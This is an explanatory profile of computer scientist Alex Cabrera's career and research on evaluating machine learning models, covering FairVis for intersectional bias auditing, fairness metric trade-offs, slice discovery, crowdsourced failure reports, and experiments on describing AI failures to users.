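# The career of Ángel Alexander Cabrera, from Georgia Tech to Zeno

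## Education, fellowships, internships and advisers

Ángel Alexander Cabrera, who goes by Alex, is a computer scientist who builds software for finding where machine learning models fail. These models are programs that learn a task, such as transcribing speech or labeling photographs, from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Cabrera studied computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta from 2015 to 2019 and began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in autumn 2019. As a doctoral student, he co-founded Zeno, a platform for evaluating AI systems.

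Most of this work addresses a problem with how developers evaluate models. They usually rely on an aggregate metric, a single number such as accuracy that they compute over a whole test set of examples with known answers. This makes models easy to rank, but because the number is an average, it can hide systematic failures, which are errors that a model makes repeatedly on one recognizable type of input.

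Suppose a speech transcription model gets 900 of 1,000 recordings right, so that its accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that 100 of the recordings come from speakers from one continent, and that the model gets only 50 of those right. On the other 900 recordings it must then have got 850 right, or about 94%. The aggregate metric is the weighted average of the two results:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% ≈ 90%

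A model that was right 90% of the time for every kind of speaker would get the same score.

The 100 recordings are a subgroup, a part of a dataset whose members share stated features. They make up a tenth of the data and account for half of the model's errors. Smaller subgroups affect the aggregate metric less. If the model failed on all ten recordings of a rarer kind, the metric would drop by only one percentage point. Small subgroups are also hard to measure. A result of 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way on 100 recordings and about thirty on ten.

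Behavioral evaluation means checking a model's outputs on specific types of input instead of relying on an aggregate metric. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presented a general tool for doing this. Later that year, Cabrera made the case for behavioral evaluation to prospective applicants for a research program of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. His slides, *Generative AI Evaluation Platform* (Cabrera, 2023), use the example of a model that summarizes text with 76% accuracy. That figure alone does not show whether the summaries hold up for very long texts, stick to the facts in the source, or leak sensitive information. Performance on long texts can be checked by measuring accuracy on that subgroup, but an accuracy score may not register leaks at all, so behavioral evaluation can also require new measurements.

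### Georgia Tech, 2015 to 2019

Cabrera entered Georgia Tech in August 2015 as a Stamps President's Scholar and held the scholarship until May 2019. According to Polo Chau, the professor who later supervised his research there, it covered the cost of attending the university and went to ten students.

The fullest account of these years is Georgia Tech's April 2019 profile, *College of Computing Student Alex Cabrera Wins Love Family Foundation Scholarship*. His early engineering projects included leading the software team for PROX-1, a student satellite that was still awaiting launch on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket when the profile was published. He was a teaching assistant for three semesters in CS 1332, the course on data structures and algorithms. He also worked as a campus tour guide and helped organize the 2017 national convention of Stamps scholars, which Georgia Tech hosted.

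He interned at Google in the summers of 2016, 2017 and 2018. He built an analytics dashboard for monitoring errors in Google Maps, designed an anomaly detection system to flag unusual data in the company's processing pipelines, and worked on new car features for Android Auto, Google's system for using a phone through a car's display. Like his later tools, the dashboard and the anomaly detector help people notice when a large system is going wrong. However, a data pipeline fault is usually a change from the system's earlier behavior, while a machine learning model can fail on the same kind of input from the day of its release without ever looking anomalous.

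According to Georgia Tech, Cabrera liked the research most in his internships, and he looked for more of it in his junior year. He joined the Polo Club of Data Science, Chau's research group, which combines machine learning with visualization to build interactive tools for understanding large datasets and models. Chau says he recruited Cabrera "right away" after seeing what he had already done, and dates Cabrera's time in the group from spring 2018 to spring 2019. In that first spring, according to Chau's lists, the group had four doctoral students and six undergraduates, including Cabrera.

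His first project concerned image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture. A deep learning classifier passes the picture's pixels through many layers of calculation, and training on examples sets the numbers in those layers, often millions of them. Reading those numbers doesn't explain why a label is wrong, so researchers on interpretation try to work out what in the picture the label depends on. Cabrera worked on this problem with the doctoral student Fred Hohman, Jason Lin and Chau in *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation*. They presented it on June 18, 2018, in Salt Lake City, at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the leading conference in its field. It was a demo, which is a smaller contribution than a full conference paper, but it is Cabrera's earliest public research on the approach he has used since, which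 is to give people interactive programs for exploring a model's behavior.

The group also introduced him to questions of fairness. With Chau and Jamie Morgenstern, a theoretical computer scientist at Georgia Tech, he began the research that became FairVis, a tool for finding groups of people for whom a model performs worse. He told the university that he wanted to make "usable tools for fairness" for model developers.

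Cabrera won two awards in his last spring as an undergraduate. One was the $10,000 Love Family Foundation Scholarship, which is awarded for grades. It goes to the graduating senior with the "most outstanding scholastic record of all members of the class", according to Georgia Tech's *Computing, Business Students Share Top Honor* (2019). The associate and assistant deans of the university's six colleges choose the winner, and in 2019 they chose both Cabrera, who had a 4.0 grade average, and Meredith Wolpert, a business student. Chau calls it Georgia Tech's highest award for a graduating senior, while the university's own announcements describe it in some places as "the highest" and in others as "one of the highest".

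The National Science Foundation awards its Graduate Research Fellowship through a national competition based on promise in research. The fellowship mattered more for what followed because it funds full-time, research-based master's and doctoral study in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. More than 14,000 people applied in the 2026 round. Georgia Tech's *College of Sciences Students and Alumni Awarded Prestigious NSF Fellowships* (2026) describes a fellowship as worth $159,000, with three years of funding that includes money for tuition. The amounts were probably different in 2019, when Cabrera won his.

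### Carnegie Mellon, from 2019

Cabrera took the fellowship to the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, part of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. The field is broad, and the projects the institute presents as its achievements include a game that teaches decimals, protection against phishing scams, and research on the effects of AI in child welfare. Someone studying model failures in a machine learning department would tend to ask how to make the model fail less often, whereas in human-computer interaction it is equally natural to ask whether the people who build or use the model can find its failures, and what they do once they know about them.

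He had two advisers, Adam Perer and Jason Hong. *Jason Hong's Homepage* lists "Alex Cabrera (with Adam Perer)" among the former members of Hong's research group. Perer's selected papers include four that he wrote with both Cabrera and Hong, published between 2020 and 2023.

Perer works on data visualization. He calls his research human-centered data science, and it combines statistics, machine learning and interactive graphics to help analysts at each stage of their work. He earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland and was a research scientist at IBM before joining Carnegie Mellon, where he co-directs the Data Interaction Group. His earlier papers present visual tools for studying social networks and medical histories. Another, from 2018, is very close to Cabrera's interests. It presents a visual debugger for sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence, such as a German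 sentence, into another, such as its English translation. Perer has also studied how clinicians respond when an AI system recommends a treatment.

Hong came to AI from privacy and security. His research on phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up information such as passwords, led him to co-found Wombat Security in 2008. The security firm Proofpoint bought the company in 2018. Another of his projects, PrivacyGrade, compared more than a million Android apps with a model of what people expect an app to do with their data. Behavioral evaluation is similar in that it also tests what software does against what people want from it. Hong now lists AI fairness and bias among his fields too. In November 2025 he described a talk on auditing AI systems for bias as a summary of his team's past six years of research, so that work would have begun in about 2019, the year Cabrera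 arrived. Hong became professor emeritus at the end of 2024.

Cabrera's first supervisor, Chau, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2012 with a thesis on making sense of large graphs. Hong sat on the thesis committee and lists Chau among his former group members. Neither man says that this connection influenced where Cabrera went next, and there were other reasons to choose Carnegie Mellon, one of the main centers of the field.

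Cabrera also spent time at Apple's AI and machine learning division and at Microsoft Research, most likely between mid-2019 and autumn 2023, during his doctorate. His speaker's biography for a talk to the MLOps Community, an association of engineers who run machine learning systems, lists both companies along with Google (Cabrera and Becker, 2023, *Authoring Interactive, Shareable AI Evaluation Reports with Zeno*). The biography is dated November 1, 2023, while Georgia Tech's profile of April 2019 mentions only his summers at Google.

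At least one collaborator from Atlanta had gone to Apple as well. Hohman, Cabrera's co-author on the CVPR demo, defended his thesis in October 2020 and, according to Chau, is now a research scientist there. A publication list at Universität Ulm also credits both men on *Symphony*, a paper about composing interactive interfaces for machine learning.

### After 2023

The November 2023 biography describes Cabrera as both a doctoral candidate and a co-founder of Zeno. His undated GitHub profile, cabreraalex, describes him as a "PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University". The sources disagree on what he did next. Hong, whose homepage has news up to November 2025, writes that Cabrera is "now at an AI startup". Chau lists him as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, as does Georgia Tech's *Our Students*, an undated list of visualization alumni.

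Hong's version is preferable. Someone who keeps a list of former students could easily leave "PhD student" on it for years after it stops being true, but is unlikely to write "now at an AI startup" before the student has left. Hong also co-supervised the doctorate. However, his list is not fully up to date, since it gives Chau's title as associate professor, although Chau became a full professor in August 2024. The entry on Cabrera may also be out of date, so we can't tell from it what he was doing in 2026.

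Hong does not name the startup, which could be Zeno or another company, and the reliable public record of Cabrera's employment ends there. Hong's list mixes postdoctoral researchers with doctoral and some master's students and gives no degrees, so it is good evidence that Cabrera left the group but weaker evidence of when, or whether, he finished his doctorate. Neither Hong nor Perer gives a dissertation title, date or committee.

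## FairVis and the search for groups a model treats worse

FairVis came out of Cabrera's fairness research with Morgenstern and Chau. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a visual analytics system, which combines computation with interactive charts so that a person can explore data and test hunches. The paper's other authors were Will Epperson, Fred Hohman and Minsuk Kahng, also at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech, a workshop on debugging machine learning models accepted the research for its May 2019 meeting.

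FairVis was designed to find intersectional bias, meaning worse treatment of a group defined by several features at once. Such bias may not show when a developer examines each feature alone. The best-known example comes from the Gender Shades study, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify gender from photographs of faces. Overall accuracy was around 90%, but it was nearly 100% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65% for darker-skinned women, a far bigger gap than either sex or skin color showed separately.

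Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the problem with colored shapes. In their example, accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by one feature, but is as low as 40% for groups defined by two features. The counts below are one way to produce those figures.

| | Circles | Squares | Both shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 of 5 right (40%) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Red | 10 of 13 (77%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
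| Both colors | 12 of 18 (67%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 25 of 36 (69%) |

The model does only slightly worse on blue shapes than on red ones, and only slightly worse on circles than on squares. Its failures on blue circles hardly show in the average for blue shapes or the average for circles, because blue squares and red circles are more numerous and the model does well on both.

With two features, a developer can check every cell of the table, but the number of cells grows quickly as features are added. A dataset with ten features and four possible values for each has 10 × 4 = 40 subgroups defined by a single feature. Pairs of features add 45 × 16 = 720, and triples add 120 × 64 = 7,680. If a subgroup can use any number of features, each feature has five options, because it either takes one of its four values or is left unspecified. That makes 5¹⁰ − 1, or 9,765,624, subgroups. Just over a million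 of these specify all ten features, so most of those are empty in a dataset of 50,000 people.

As *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes, Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness toward others. Their method assumed that someone had already listed the groups to protect, while FairVis was meant for cases where no such list exists.

### How the audit works

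The developer loads a table of data with the true labels and the model's predictions. FairVis draws a histogram of each feature. The developer starts with the groups they already worry about. Ticking "race" and "sex" creates a group for every combination of their values, while ticking particular values creates a single group.

To compare subgroups, FairVis then draws a strip plot for each metric the developer chooses. Each plot is a horizontal scale with one mark per subgroup and another for the dataset average. Pointing at a group highlights it on every scale, so a group with good recall but a bad false positive rate stands out. A slider hides groups below a chosen size.

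The third step is to inspect subgroups that FairVis suggests. It finds them by clustering:

1. A script turns each row of the table into zeros and ones, with a 1 for every value that the person has.
2. The k-means algorithm places K centers among the rows, assigns each row to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its rows, and repeats until the assignments settle. The developer sets K. A small K gives large, loosely defined clusters and a large K gives small, sharper ones.
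3. FairVis works out which features define each cluster.
4. It computes the performance metrics for each cluster, and the developer sorts the clusters by whichever metric matters, worst first.

The third of these operations uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a feature's values are spread. For feature i in cluster k,

S(k, i) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the cluster's members with value v, and the sum runs over all the feature's values. If everybody in the cluster has the same value, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, a cluster that is 99% male scores 0.06 on sex, and an evenly split one scores 0.69. FairVis puts the features with the lowest entropy at the top of the cluster's description, each with its most common value.

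A weakness of this method is that entropy measures how uniform a cluster is, not how it differs from the rest of the dataset. If 90% of the people in a dataset come from one country, that country will rank high in the description of many clusters, whether or not it has anything to do with the errors. The developer can catch this by comparing the cluster's histogram with the whole dataset's, which FairVis also displays.

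Once a group looks suspicious, the developer can ask for similar ones. FairVis measures the distance between groups k and k′ by adding up, over every feature f, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of values:

D(k, k′) = Σ JS(G(k, f) ‖ G(k′, f))

Here G(k, f) is the distribution of feature f in group k. The divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no value in common. For two groups that the developer defined by hand, the sum would merely be the number of features on which they differ, so FairVis instead changes one or two feature values and looks for the most surprising changes in performance. If two nearly identical groups perform very differently, the feature that separates them is a clue to the cause. If both perform badly, the problem may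 affect a broader group.

Finally, the developer compares two groups in detail. FairVis shows their metrics side by side, along with the features that define each group and its base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive.

### Conflicting measures of fairness

FairVis offers ten metrics: accuracy, recall, specificity, precision, negative predictive value, F1 score, and the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates. All are calculated from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Some pairs give the same information, such as recall and the false negative rate, which always add up to 100%, so there are fewer than ten distinct choices. Choosing is still hard because some of the metrics conflict.

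Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied models that give each person a probability, and considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to be positive, whichever group they belong to.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out to be positive have the same average score in every group.
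- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for people who turn out to be negative.

They proved that no method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Alexandra Chouldechova found a parallel result for yes-or-no predictions, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also sets out. It rests on an identity that holds for any classifier:

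false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

where p is the group's base rate. Take two groups of 1,000 people, one in which 500 reoffend and one in which 300 do. Suppose that in both groups the model has a precision of 70% and misses 30% of reoffenders. In the first group it correctly flags 350 people and wrongly flags 150, which is 30% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second it correctly flags 210 and wrongly flags 90, or 13% of 700. The model is equally precise and equally sensitive for both groups, yet an innocent member of the first is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm.

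Which inequality is worse depends on what the model is for, and no calculation can settle it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further checks, equal false positive rates for decisions about detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of the gap in base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires data close to one of the exceptions. But *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied conflicting criteria once the researchers allowed small disparities. These findings are compatible because the conflict shrinks as base rates converge or predictions improve. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility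 with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) adds that equal error rates and equal precision can also coexist if people change their behavior in response to the decision rule.

### The recidivism and income cases

The most famous dispute over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing a violent crime. It uses more than 100 factors, and *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) lists it among the algorithms that help US judges decide whom to detain before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. A follow-up study concluded that its scores were well calibrated, and both findings can be true when base rates differ between groups.

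Cabrera and colleagues used ProPublica's data to show how an imagined data scientist would audit the tool. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and an arrest within two years as reoffending. The data scientist compares every combination of race and sex and finds that accuracy ranges from about 50% to 100%. African-American men have the highest false positive rate, 43% compared with an average of about 29%. Almost 60% of them were arrested within two years, compared with just over 40% of Caucasian men.

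The data scientist becomes suspicious because the gap in false positive rates between these two groups is far larger than the gap in base rates, but that comparison is a poor test of the model. With base rates of 60% and 40%, equal precision and equal miss rates, the identity makes one group's false positive rate 2.25 times the other's. A rate of 43% for African-American men would then imply 19% for Caucasian men, a gap of 24 points, when the base rates differ by only 20. So the larger gap in false positives doesn't indicate an additional fault in the model. It may still be a good reason not to use the model for detention, but that is a judgment about which criterion should come first.

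Most of the suggested groups with the highest false positive rates consist of African-American men, but the fifth-highest is a cluster of 249 people, mainly Caucasian women with a felony charge, with a rate of 39%. About 55% of the cluster did not reoffend, so the rate is based on roughly 137 people and has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which just excludes the average of 29%. However, the margin does not account for the cluster having been picked from near the top of a list sorted by false positive rate.

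In the income case, the data scientist knows of no likely bias in advance. Her model, a small neural network, predicts with 85% accuracy who earns under $50,000 a year, so that a lender can offer loan forgiveness. More than two thirds of the people in the data are men. Accuracy is almost ten points higher for women, although precision and recall are higher for men. Of the groups FairVis suggests, the one with the lowest accuracy, around 71%, is mainly married women listed as wives. Among groups similar to that one, the model is least accurate for married women listed as somebody's child. There are only 44 of them, and fewer than 20% have a positive label. The data scientist suspects that the small size and the skewed base rate explain the low accuracy. The small size might, but skew alone makes high accuracy easier, because a model that labeled all 44 negative would be right more than 80%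 of the time.

### How well the suggestions work

Cabrera and colleagues evaluated FairVis only through these two scenarios, which they wrote themselves. They did not run a user study or measure how often the suggested groups were useful, and they left this for future work. The COMPAS scenario mostly recovers a disparity that ProPublica had already published. FairVis handled only tables and yes-or-no predictions.

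In a later review, *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024) write that FairVis targets practitioners "who already understand where bias might emerge". This fits the part of the tool where developers define groups by hand. The suggested groups were meant to help everyone else, but there is less evidence that they do. K-means groups people by similarity and ignores whether the model was right about them, so a cluster will match a systematic failure only if the people affected are also similar in most other ways.

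Research on slice discovery, the use of algorithms to propose subgroups on which a model performs badly, gives some idea of how much k-means can miss. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on four image datasets with known failures. For each failure, a method's score was the share of the ten most typical images in its best-matching cluster that belonged to the failing group. With an ordinary neural network, k-means scored between 5% and 20%, while Domino, which takes errors into account when it forms clusters, scored between 44% and 75%. These figures don't transfer directly to FairVis, because k-means was clustering a network's internal representation of images rather than a table of personal features. But the likely reason Konforti and colleagues give for its low scores, that k-means ignores errors, applies to both.

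A method that recovers known failures may still mislead the person who reads its output. Cabrera helped test this at Carnegie Mellon in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning or computer vision. Each student saw 12 sets of up to 20 photographs and wrote down, for each set, what kind of image an object-detection model seemed to fail on. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know which was which.

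The researchers then collected new images that matched each description and ran the model on them. They called a hypothesis correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for that type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. How well a description fitted the images did not predict whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were right only 60% of the time, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. The three students who saw each set all agreed on its meaning for just a quarter of the algorithms' sets.

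Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms are too good at collecting errors. An algorithm might gather the few snowy photographs that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right, leading the viewer to conclude that snow is the problem. FairVis is less prone to this because its clustering ignores errors, but its labels also describe its clusters only approximately. The 71% accuracy is for a cluster made up mainly of married women, not for married women as a whole. FairVis does let the developer create the exact group and check its accuracy, which the study's interface did not allow.

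Newer tools give people more control over the search. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), from the group of Cabrera's adviser Adam Perer, presents a system that searches for exact rules, such as "married and aged 45 to 65", and lets users edit them. To reduce false discoveries, it ranks rules on one part of the data and displays their results on another. Thirteen data scientists tried it for about an hour each, and several found patterns they had not expected. Five still wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or spurious correlation. The study did not compare the system with another tool. Evidence from users remains scarce in this field. *HiBug2* (2025), for example, reports a study in which four participants said which of two methods they preferred.

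Any tool that sorts many groups and shows the worst is at serious risk of picking groups that look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a check for this, which shuffles the group labels at random to see how large a gap can arise by luck. To pass, an observed gap must exceed that level and reappear in held-back data. On samples from two public tests of language models, an existing slice discovery method found groups with high error rates, but none of the patterns the researchers chose to test passed the check.

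The check often misses real disparities when samples are small. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 examples, it confirmed a real gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and it succeeded in about 80% of runs only when the gap was at least 36 points. A developer with a small dataset therefore has to choose between reporting some disparities that are due to chance and missing most of the moderate ones that are real. Collecting more data on the suspected group avoids this choice, and the data scientist in the income scenario decides to do that.

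## Doctoral studies of how people learn where a model fails

FairVis could search only through features already recorded in a table. A photograph has no column for thin glasses frames or a shadow across the eyes, so a model can fail on either and no recorded feature will show it. During his doctorate, Cabrera studied how developers discover failures of this kind, how they check that a failure is systematic, and what happens when they tell the people who use the model.

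### Failure reports and Deblinder

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues proposed asking the people who see a model's mistakes to describe them. They called these descriptions failure reports, after the bug reports that users send to software companies. An engineer can often fix a bug from one good report, because faulty code leaves traces such as a log of the steps before a crash. A neural network leaves no such trace, and any single wrong answer may be a one-off, so a developer needs many similar reports before suspecting a systematic failure.

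The most useful question to ask users about a model's error depends on the task. When a model misses somebody's glasses, the error is obvious, so it helps to ask why it happened. A caption can be wrong in many ways, so it is more useful to ask how it is wrong. The researchers collected both kinds of report through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw three images that a model had got wrong and earned $1 for about five minutes' work. They wrote 163 reports on a glasses detector, which was over 99% accurate, and 55 on a captioning model.

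The researchers then built Deblinder, a visual analytics tool that places key phrases from the reports on a map. It converts each phrase into 300 numbers, chosen so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then reduces those numbers to two coordinates, which puts "frames" near "rims" and "helmet" near "hat". Common phrases appear in larger type. The developer clicks on a phrase, reads the reports it came from and adds the relevant ones to a named hypothesis, such as "the model misses clear frames".

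The reports can't confirm such a hypothesis, because they cover only the model's errors, and the model may be right about most people with clear frames. The workers may also have named the wrong cause. For example, the model might have failed because the people with clear frames were all wearing their glasses low on the nose.

Deblinder offers a test for each of these problems. The developer can search Flickr for more photos of people with clear frames, run the model on them and see how often it is right. The developer can also darken the frames in a photo and see whether the model's answer changes.

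Ten AI practitioners, eight doctoral candidates and two software developers, tried the tool for up to an hour each. Seven proposed that the glasses detector failed on thin, clear or missing rims, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. This agreement is less impressive because all ten were reading the same reports. The main attraction of failure reports is that users of a released model might report failures that are absent from the developer's test data. The study did not test this, because the workers saw only errors that the researchers had already identified.

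A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the hypotheses were useful. The researchers trained the glasses detector on random subsets of its original photographs and added one of three sets of images:

- 600 more photographs from the original collection
- 644 ordinary web photographs of people with and without glasses
- 673 web photographs chosen to match the practitioners' hypotheses, showing clear frames or covered faces

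The third set gave the best results at almost every training set size. Its advantage over the second set means that the improvement didn't come merely from adding new photographs from the web. The benefit shrank as the original training data grew to tens of thousands of images.

Failure reports work only where people can judge the output. Most people can tell that a caption is wrong, but few could say why a model misread a table of financial data. Reports about X-rays would have to come from radiologists.

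### How data scientists investigate a model

The design of Deblinder drew on research into sensemaking, the process by which people gather evidence, form hypotheses and test them. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, a 2022 journal article on sensemaking, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues argued that data scientists had plenty of analysis tools, but that no general theory described how people work out what a model has learned. Their framework describes how data scientists form a mental model, an internal picture of how a system behaves, including when it tends to fail.

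They used the framework to design AIFinnity, a tool for analyzing models that handle both images and text. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using it to pick a captioning model. The tool's workflow matched how they reasoned, and they found and validated a variety of model behaviors. This is modest support for the framework, because people who have just learned a tool may describe their thinking in its terms. The paper is on Microsoft Research's website, so the work probably came from Cabrera's time there.

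The tool people use can also affect which failures they find. *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* describes a study in which 60 participants looked for gender bias in a captioning model. Masking parts of an image let some participants test particular visual cues. Filtering captions instead revealed broader differences in the language the model used for men and women.

A good tool doesn't help if developers don't use it. For *Symphony*, Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine people at Apple who worked on machine learning products. The interviewees wanted better ways to look at their data and models, but most made do with improvised methods. One looked through icons by hand in a file browser. Another would not immediately use anything that took more than five or ten minutes.

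Symphony is a set of interchangeable charts that work both in the notebooks where data scientists write code and on web pages for colleagues who don't program. Selecting images in one chart highlights them in the others. The researchers held design sessions with 31 people from ten teams and built a first set of 11 components, including a version of FairVis. Cabrera worked on Symphony while at Apple, according to a footnote in the paper, and Apple (2022) listed the paper among the company's papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

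Three Apple teams then tried Symphony on their own data. One was training a model to recognize icons in apps. Its members knew that their dataset probably contained duplicates, but they believed that their procedures kept copies of the same icon from appearing in both the training and the test data. Symphony's duplicate finder showed that many icons were in both, so the model was being tested partly on icons it had been trained on. The team member using the tool also noticed a group of test images that were all PNG files, although the training set contained only JPEGs. The team member did not yet know whether the model failed on PNG images and wanted to test it on them separately.

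Before each session, the researchers loaded the team's data and suitable charts into a notebook. The sessions therefore show that people find problems once the charts are in front of them, but not whether busy teams would do the setup themselves, which was the obstacle the interviewees had described. All the participants also worked for one large company.

### Telling users about known failures

Developers may not be able to fix a confirmed failure before people start using the model. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether telling users about the failure helps. They used behavior descriptions, which are short statements of how the model performs on one subgroup. One example is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

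Behavior descriptions are meant to support appropriate reliance: accepting an AI's output when it is likely right and overriding it when it is likely wrong. Explanations of AI outputs often have the same aim but give different information. An explanation of a spam filter's decision might highlight the words that led it to flag a message, while a behavior description gives the filter's record on messages of that type but not the reason it fails on them. Earlier studies had found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more whether it is right or wrong, which can make them do worse than they would alone.

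The researchers took three design principles from earlier work:

- **Actionable:** the description should help the user decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead.
- **Simple:** it should be short and easy to remember, because people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to define, and too much detail can make errors harder to spot.
- **Significant:** it should cover only failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly.

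They recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one of three tasks: deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, or identifying birds from ten species. Within each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw an AI's answer for every item, and 25 saw the AI's answers together with behavior descriptions. After exclusions, mostly for failing an attention check, each of the nine groups had about 23 people.

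Each participant labeled 30 items. Twenty came from the whole dataset, and the AI was right on 19 of them. The other ten came from two subgroups of five items each. The AI was right on two items in the first subgroup and one in the second.

| Task | First subgroup (AI 40% accurate) | Second subgroup (AI 20% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
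| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The descriptions appeared only on these ten items and gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item or the rate at which it confused the two classes. The researchers simulated the AI, choosing which answers would be wrong so that everyone saw the same number of errors. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 items (73%).

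### Results of the experiment

People who worked alone were right on 56% of the reviews and about 90% of the satellite images. The next table shows how much the AI changed overall accuracy. The gains are the midpoints of the 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Task | AI only, compared with no AI | AI and descriptions, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | No significant difference | 14 points higher (6 to 22) |
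| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | No significant difference | 8 points higher (0 to 16) |

For birds, people with descriptions did better on average than the AI alone or people alone. But both significant gains were over people working without AI. People with descriptions did not score significantly higher overall than people who saw only the AI's answers in any of the three tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the combination of AI and descriptions than for the descriptions themselves.

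Cabrera and colleagues concluded that descriptions helped in two ways. First, they prompted people to correct the AI where it was weak, most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they trusted a system that was wrong four times out of five. People who also saw the descriptions avoided this drop. They knew that the AI confused two particular species, so they also knew which answer to consider instead.

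The second way was by making people more willing to accept the AI's answers on everything else, which the researchers hadn't expected. They think an AI seems more dependable when its errors are limited to types of item that people can recognize.

In the review task, a score of 56% is about 17 reviews out of 30, and a gain of 14 points brings it to 21. On the 20 ordinary reviews, people with descriptions scored about 20 points higher than people with no AI, a gain of four reviews, so practically all of the improvement came from reviews that carried no description. Accuracy did not change significantly on the short reviews or those full of exclamation marks.

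But the AI's answers alone had already raised accuracy on the ordinary reviews by about 13 points. The descriptions seem to have added another seven, less than the margin of error of roughly ten points on each estimate. On the ordinary bird pictures, people with descriptions also did not differ significantly from people with only the AI. Greater reliance is a plausible second effect, but this experiment did not establish it.

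The participants also made poor use of the descriptions on reviews. Accepting all of the AI's answers would have given them 22 correct out of 30, more than they averaged in any condition. Since a review is either genuine or fake, they could also have reversed the AI's answer whenever it was described as usually wrong, which would have given them 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 correct, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these descriptions didn't make it clear enough what to do. A message such as "the AI is usually wrong about reviews this short, so consider the opposite answer" might have worked better, but they did not test one.

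The satellite task left little room for improvement because people were already right about 90% of the time without help, and they noticed the AI's mistakes on clouds and golf courses without being warned. The AI raised their accuracy on the ordinary images by about five percentage points, too little to produce a significant difference over all 30 images.

Descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. The researchers had predicted increases in all three, but most participants already viewed the AI favorably without descriptions, which left little room for an increase. The result is mildly reassuring for companies that worry about admitting a product's faults, although a moderate loss of trust could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

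### Fixing the model instead

Cabrera and colleagues argue that a developer who knows where a neural network fails cannot fix it the way an engineer corrects a line of code. Developers interviewed in earlier research said that fixing one failure could cause others, and some avoided updating their models for this reason. Retraining may also require data that is expensive or hard to find, such as recordings of rare accents. Descriptions can help users in the meantime, and a developer can revise them when an update changes how the model behaves.

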